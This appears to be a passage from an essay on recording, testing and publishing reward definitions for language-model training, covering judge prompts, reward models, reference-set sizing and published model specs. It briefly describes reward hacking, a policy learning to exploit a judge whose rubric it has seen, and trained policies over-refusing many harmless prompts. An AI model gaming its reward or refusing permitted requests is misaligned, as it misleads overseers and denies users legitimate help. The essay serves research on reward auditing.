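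Trained reward models go wrong too, and a supporter of judge prompts could argue that they are also harder to inspect. Criteria drift affects anyone who labels responses, so a reward model trained on those labels learns a mixture of the labellers' earlier and later standards. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee describe another problem, which they call alignment tampering. According to the AI Accelerator Institute's explanation of their paper, annotators choose the better of two responses from the model being trained, and the better one may also carry a subtle bias. The reward model learns both the quality and the bias, and reinforcement learning then strengthens both. OpenAI's goblins could have started this way.

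A reward model also gives a reader less to examine than a judge prompt does. *IRPM* (2026) notes that a Bradley–Terry model produces only a score, without any reasoning, and Wang and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to human judgements made without explicit criteria. A reviewer who reads "prefer playful answers" in a judge prompt can at least ask what "playful" will include.

But readable criteria wouldn't have exposed most of the faults in this section. A hosted judge can change while its prompt stays the same, a judge that writes its own criteria can distort them under a fixed instruction, and a penalty can start to act on a model's reasoning without a change in wording. A trained reward model has the advantage that its weights stay the same until someone replaces them. Its scores can become less reliable as the policy changes, but it will keep giving the same response essentially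 the same score. Retraining it is also harder to overlook than an edit to a prompt.

OpenAI's investigation also only partly supports the reply, because the staff found the fault by comparing scores, which would also have worked on a reward model that nobody could read. Having the Nerdy reward as a separate signal helped. If OpenAI had kept only a total, the audit could have shown that the reward favoured goblins, but not which part of it did. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues for keeping the dimensions of a reward separate, so that an imbalance between them is visible. It also acknowledges that the scorer can be wrong about qualities outside its training, and a developer would be very unlikely to create a dimension for goblins in advance.

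A team that uses judges, prompted or trained, can get some of this benefit by asking about each criterion in a separate call and saving the scores. The team would still need to know what to look for. OpenAI's staff could search for "goblin" because it is an unusual word, and users and employees had noticed it. If the Nerdy reward had made answers slightly more flattering instead, they would have had no single word to search for.

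## Recording, testing and publishing reward definitions

To check whether a reward has changed, a team has to rerun the old reward on the same responses and compare the scores. The team can start by keeping the judge prompt in a version-control system such as Git, but the rest of the reward definition may be in other files, in the command that started the run or on a provider's servers.

### What a version record has to contain

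| Item | What can happen if the record leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Judge model and exact version | A different model scores the responses under the same rubric |
| Full text sent to the judge | Two runs share a rubric but not a prompt |
| Parts of the response the judge receives | The judge starts reading the policy's reasoning, or loses part of a long answer |
| Decoding and reasoning settings | Verdicts become noisier or less careful |
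| Parser, and the score for refusals and time-outs | A failed call counts as a bad answer |
| Weights and combining rule | The same verdicts produce a different reward |
| Training steps that used this version | Nobody can tell which reward shaped which behaviour |
| Reason for the change, and who approved it | A later reader can't tell a decision from an accident |

Harbor's *Judge Criteria* documents a tool that uses a judge model to score the work of AI agents. The rubric and the judge model's name go in one text file, but a user can override the model when starting a run, without editing the file. This makes it easy to compare judges, but two runs with identical rubric files can have different rewards, so the team should save the judge's name with every score.

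Changing the judge model in Harbor can also change how much of the log of an agent's steps the judge reads. Harbor shortens the log to fit the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* describes a tool for testing models and prompts. If the user doesn't name a judge, the tool picks one based on which providers' access keys it finds: GPT-5 for an OpenAI key, Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic key and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Google key. Two colleagues with different keys could therefore run the same file with different judges. Promptfoo is for evaluation, not training, but a team might well use it to test an edited judge prompt and end up testing a different judge from the one used in training.

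A model may change even if its name doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" points to a model that the company regularly updates, most recently on 24 November 2026. A setting's effect can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company reduced some of GPT-5.2's thinking times in ChatGPT in January 2026 and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting. It restored the old level 25 days later. Few people would use ChatGPT as a judge, but settings on other products could change in the same way.

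A recorded setting may have no effect. According to Promptfoo's documentation, GPT-5 reasoning models ignore the temperature, so a record of "temperature 0" for such a judge doesn't mean its verdicts are repeatable. Providers may also add text to a prompt after the customer sends it, and the customer can save only the version sent. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's community forum, last active in February 2026, a user complains that OpenAI inserts a date into the prompt and that this breaks evaluations.

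A reward definition also needs a rule for failed judge calls. When a judge call times out, Harbor gives the affected criteria a score of 0 and logs an error. Suppose four good responses each deserve a reward of 1, but the judge times out on one of them. Under GRPO, that response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so training pushes the policy away from a good answer because of a slow server. If long responses time out more often, the reward will favour short ones even though the rubric has no criterion for length.

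A small edit to a judge prompt can have a large effect because of how the parser reads the judge's output. In Promptfoo, the judge is supposed to return both a pass-or-fail verdict and a score from 0 to 1. If the judge leaves out the verdict and the user hasn't set a threshold, any score above zero counts as a pass. An edit to the answer format that drops the verdict could therefore turn a score of 0.1 into a pass.

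The rule for combining criteria can matter as much as the criteria. If a response meets two of three equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, Harbor's weighted mean gives it 0.67, its "all-pass" rule gives 0 and its "any-pass" rule gives 1. Changing one word in the file that contains the rubric switches between these rules. Harbor rejects settings it doesn't recognise, so a spelling mistake stops the run instead of quietly changing the reward. For criteria that describe something the response should not do, the software reverses the score and saves the judge's original answer so a reviewer can check the reversal.

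Saving the judge's original answers also helps if the provider withdraws the judge. Nobody could then rerun it, even with a complete record, but the saved answers would still show how it scored each response.

### Labels that anyone can recompute

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, go further and save the smaller decisions behind each label. Their method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, produces preference labels for safety training. A language model describes the prompt and the responses, and a program does the rest:

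1. The model reads the prompt and records six attributes. One is the topic, from a list of ten. The others are yes-or-no answers: whether the prompt has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a specific method or for ordered steps.
2. For each response, the model records whether it refuses, gives useful information, includes warnings, or points to help such as a crisis line.
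3. Eight handwritten rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts.
4. A fixed ranking orders the verdicts from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance.
5. The response with the better verdict gets the preference label. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

Both responses share one set of prompt attributes, so the method can't treat the same request as innocent for one response and dangerous for the other. The software also stores the attributes and records which model, instructions, decoding settings and parser produced them, which covers much of the version record described above.

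Anyone with the stored attributes can recompute the labels without the language model. Lyu and Rahmani did this for 481 pairs and reproduced all 465 labels, along with the reasons for excluding the other 16 pairs. They also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same response. No rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes.

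Stored attributes also let a team work out how an edit would change the labels before training. Of the 465 labels, 373 prefer a helpful answer to an unjustified refusal, 90 prefer a justified refusal to a harmful answer, and two prefer partial compliance to an unjustified refusal. Swapping the top two verdicts in the ranking would change none of these labels, because no pair contains both. Moving unjustified refusal to the top would reverse 375. With an ordinary judge prompt, the team would have to run the judge again to learn this.

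However, a reproducible label can still be wrong. For example, the question "How did soldiers in the First World War protect themselves from poison gas?" is on a sensitive topic, but its framing is historical and the user isn't asking for instructions. The rules therefore class an informative answer as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified, so the label favors the answer. If the model wrongly records that the user wants ordered steps, the same answer is classed as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified. This reverses the label, and every recomputation will give the same wrong result.

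This kind of mistake was common. Six people had labelled 200 prompts, and the model returned usable attributes for 192 of them. Among these, where the human labels had a single most common answer on whether the prompt asked for ordered steps, the model matched it 76% of the time. It recorded a request for steps 43 times when that answer was no, and never missed a request when it was yes. Nobody checked the response attributes against human labels.

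Lyu and Rahmani then trained a 12-billion-parameter policy five times on the 465 labels. On average, the policies refused 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts and 40.82% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, which seems high for prompts that deserve an answer.

A second experiment compared these rule-based labels with labels from the same language model prompted directly as a judge. The labels differed on 93 of 443 pairs. Policies trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.47% of the harmless prompts, compared with 45.58% for policies trained on the judge's labels. The two sets of policies refused toxic prompts at about the same rate. So the more transparent method didn't do worse here, although the pairs had been selected for the rule-based method. The refusal detector only checked for typical refusal phrases near the start of a response, so the lower refusal rate doesn't mean the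 answers were more helpful.

The main drawback is that the rules can't use any distinction missing from the attributes. If someone asks for a method on a sensitive topic, any informative answer counts as harmful under the rules, even if it offers a safe alternative. A judge that reads the whole response could in principle detect the difference.

### How large a reference set must be

Records let a team rerun an old version of the judge. The team compares the old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled responses, called the reference set, to find out whether the new one is worse.

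Suppose a team rewrites an unclear criterion without meaning to change the objective, then runs both versions of the prompt on the same response pairs. The verdict goes from right to wrong on 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on 4%. The edit changes whether the judge is correct on 10% of pairs and lowers its accuracy by 2 percentage points.

To calculate how many pairs would reveal this, give each pair −1 if its verdict got worse, +1 if it got better and 0 otherwise. The average is −0.02 and the variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The number of pairs needed is

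n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 1,950

The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

With 200 pairs, the standard error is √(0.0996 / 200), or about 2.2 points, which is larger than the drop. The team would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the drop, and about one time in five the worse prompt would look at least as good as the old one.

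The same formula gives approximate sizes for other cases:

| Pairs on which correctness changes | To detect a 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. By this standard, the 518 labelled responses behind OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards could reliably reveal a drop of about 4 points if correctness changed on 10% of them. A set this size can catch a bad edit but can't rule out a slightly harmful one, and several such edits could add up.

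A team can reduce the number of pairs it needs by testing both versions on the same pairs. If each version were tested on a different set and accuracy were about 80%, each set would need about 6,500 pairs. The team can also make the judge less noisy, because its random changes of verdict count towards the percentage in the left-hand column. Taking the majority of several verdicts on each pair may cost less than labelling another thousand pairs.

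The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. Ten pairs of responses to one prompt provide less information than ten pairs from different prompts, so a set built from a few prompts has to be larger.

A large general test set can still miss a serious problem with a rare topic. Suppose 2% of pairs concern self-harm, and an edit cuts the judge's accuracy on them from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. If the edit changes whether the judge is correct on 10% of all pairs, reliably detecting that fall would take a general set of more than 12,000 pairs. A separate set of 50 self-harm pairs would almost certainly reveal the drop in accuracy on that topic.

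In Lyu and Rahmani's results, for example, the model returned usable attributes for 96% of the 200 prompts, but all eight failures were among the 22 self-harm prompts that the dataset marked as harmful, a failure rate of 36% for that group. In each case, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of the attributes. That could be a suitable reply to a person in distress, but the labelling program can't use it. The model did return usable attributes for 19 other self-harm prompts that only looked unsafe.

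With 22 prompts, the true failure rate could be from about 20% to 57%, and even the lower end would justify an investigation. Small topic sets can reveal large failures like this one, but detecting a 2-point drop within a topic would take as many pairs as detecting it overall, so a team has to decide in advance which topics deserve their own set.

### Recovering criteria from verdicts

A reference set can reveal only the faults its labels cover, and a team can't label for a fault nobody has thought of. The team can look for other faults by working out which criteria would explain the judge's verdicts.

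Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a problem of compression. Given a dataset of choices between responses, they look for a short list of principles, c, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible:

maximise agreement( original choices, model's choices when given c ), with at most n principles in c

Their method has five steps:

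1. A language model reads each pair and the choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the original choice.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keeps the best n.

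The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences, after reversing every label so that the worse response counted as better. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. In a larger test with 324 pairs in each half, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can therefore detect that a dataset rewards something unusual. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, another case of a weaker judge failing to follow criteria that oppose its usual preferences.

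A team could run this method on its judge's verdicts from before and after an edit or a provider's update, and compare the two lists of principles. A new principle about length or flattery would be worth investigating even if nobody had complained.

But the method would probably miss rare habits. By default, it discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data, to avoid overly specific ones. A preference for goblins would almost certainly fall below that limit. A team looking for such habits would have to lower the limit and read many more useless principles.

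Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy", non-unique compression. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, measured how serious that is. It separates the list of principles from the executor, which turns the list into a final choice. One executor is a language model that reads the whole list, and another is a simple majority vote among the principles. With the same principles, these two executors agreed on only 73.4% of choices.

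Models also differed in how they applied the principles. When two models applied the same principle to the same pair and both considered it relevant, they favoured the same response 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% within a single model. Clifford and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate a constitution together with its executor.

The researchers' refined method, ICAI+, improved the results slightly. It tests candidate principles early, drops the poor ones and rewrites the borderline ones using examples where they fail. This raised agreement between the two executors to 78.4%, but the language model still reproduced only 65.5% of the human choices, up from 64.5%. Guessing would give 50%. A list of principles recovered this way leaves out much of what determined the choices.

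Different procedures can also produce different lists of principles that explain the same data equally well, so a changed list is weak evidence that the objective changed. Before interpreting a change, the team should extract principles twice from the same verdicts to see how much the list varies, just as it would repeat an unchanged prompt before testing a reworded one.

### Keeping a log of reasons

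Tests may show that a reward has changed, but finding out whether the change was intended requires a written history. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from February 2022, proposed a document to accompany systems trained with reinforcement learning, alongside existing documents that describe datasets and models. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) then set out a full template.

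A Reward Report has six sections: basic details of the system, what the developers want it to optimise and why, who it affects, how the reward works, how they evaluated the system, and how they will maintain it. The template calls for measures that developers watch but leave out of the reward, known cases of reward hacking, and, if the reward combines several terms, how the developers chose the weights.

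The maintenance section is the most useful for a team that edits judge prompts. It includes a schedule for reviewing the report, a list of events that should prompt an earlier review, and a changelog of what changed, when and why. Gilbert and colleagues describe the changelog as the main difference from other documentation, which usually describes a system at one moment.

Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. They worked with its designers on the report, which raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its operation. Someone who read only a description of the model would not learn the answers.

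The template predates the use of prompted judges as rewards but needs little adaptation. An entry for the brevity edit described earlier might read: "From step 400, accuracy 0.7 and brevity 0.3, replacing accuracy 0.5 and detail 0.5. Reason: users find answers too long. Expected effect: shorter answers, no loss of accuracy. Reverse if accuracy on the reference set falls by 2 points." Recording the expected effect lets the team check the trained policy against it. If the answers also become ruder, the team can see from the log that this was not intended.

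A changelog can miss objective drift, since nobody writes an entry for a change they haven't noticed. The list of events that prompt a review helps because software can check for some of them. Gilbert and colleagues suggest including a measure crossing a safety threshold. For a judge, the event could be a change in verdicts on the reference set, an increase in failed calls or a new model version from the provider.

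### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

People outside a company rarely see such records. They can read the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | People | Claude, Anthropic's model |
| Stated use in training | A target to train towards and evaluate against | Used at several stages, including to create training data and rank responses |
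| Record of changes | Dated notes and published versions | A promise to keep an up-to-date version online |
| Contains the judge prompts used in training | No | No |

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is not a complete account of how the company trains its models. Different behaviours need different training methods, and the Model Spec leaves out details that may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, but people from several departments have to approve it, which makes the process much slower than editing a judge prompt.

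The Model Spec has a good public record of its changes. OpenAI's release notes describe updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The September update renamed the highest level of authority "Root" and placed it above the "System" level, which had previously been its equal. The August update clarified how models should handle false premises, removed guidance written for older models, and made "a few other small changes and copy edits". Readers can find those smaller changes by comparing versions, because *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that OpenAI would publish the source text on GitHub for anyone to reuse.

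This history records changes in what OpenAI intends, which may not coincide with changes in the reward. The company usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and acknowledges that training may lag behind an update. A reward can also change while the Model Spec stays the same. OpenAI publishes tests that check finished models against the document. Outsiders can use these to look for a mismatch, but they can't trace one to a particular reward.

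Anthropic discloses a more direct connection to training. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that Claude uses the constitution to create several kinds of training data, including conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values and rankings of possible responses. The rankings could serve as preference labels, but Anthropic doesn't publish the instructions Claude receives for ranking responses or say how much the rankings contribute. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts the constitution at more than 35,000 tokens, which leaves a judge a great deal to interpret. Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that two judges using it could often reach different verdicts.

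The document was already in use when it was published. Willison reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025, and that Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed the company had used the text in training. For a short time, the public knew about the document only because the model could reproduce it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't cover everything. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice, but the constitution is meant to take precedence if they conflict.

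One reason for publishing Claude's constitution, one of its lead authors told Lawfare, is that people otherwise can't tell whether a model's bad behaviour was intended or a mistake. If Claude's behaviour contradicts the constitution, readers can conclude that something went wrong, but not whether the fault was in a judge prompt, a reward model or the data.

*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, which summarises a discussion among about 15 people who work on AI safety, recommends greater transparency about how Anthropic trains Claude's character. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi wants Anthropic to commit to consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change to the constitution, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either. In its announcement, Anthropic promises a current version but doesn't mention a change history, so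 anyone who wants to compare versions might have to save copies.

Outsiders would learn more about the reward from judge prompts than from either document. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI included the principles given to its AI labeller, but those were for a research model. There is a reasonable argument against publishing the prompts for current models. Zvi points out that public discussion of the constitution will end up in the training data of future models. Published judge prompts would too, and a policy trained on a description of how the judge scores answers may learn to exploit the judge, much as the small science model may have learned its empty claims from a teacher that had seen the rubric.

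A company could avoid this by publishing only a hash of each reward definition and the date it took effect. The hashes wouldn't reveal the text, but they would show how often the definition changed. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could later confirm that each text matched its hash, then read the log to see who approved each change and why.
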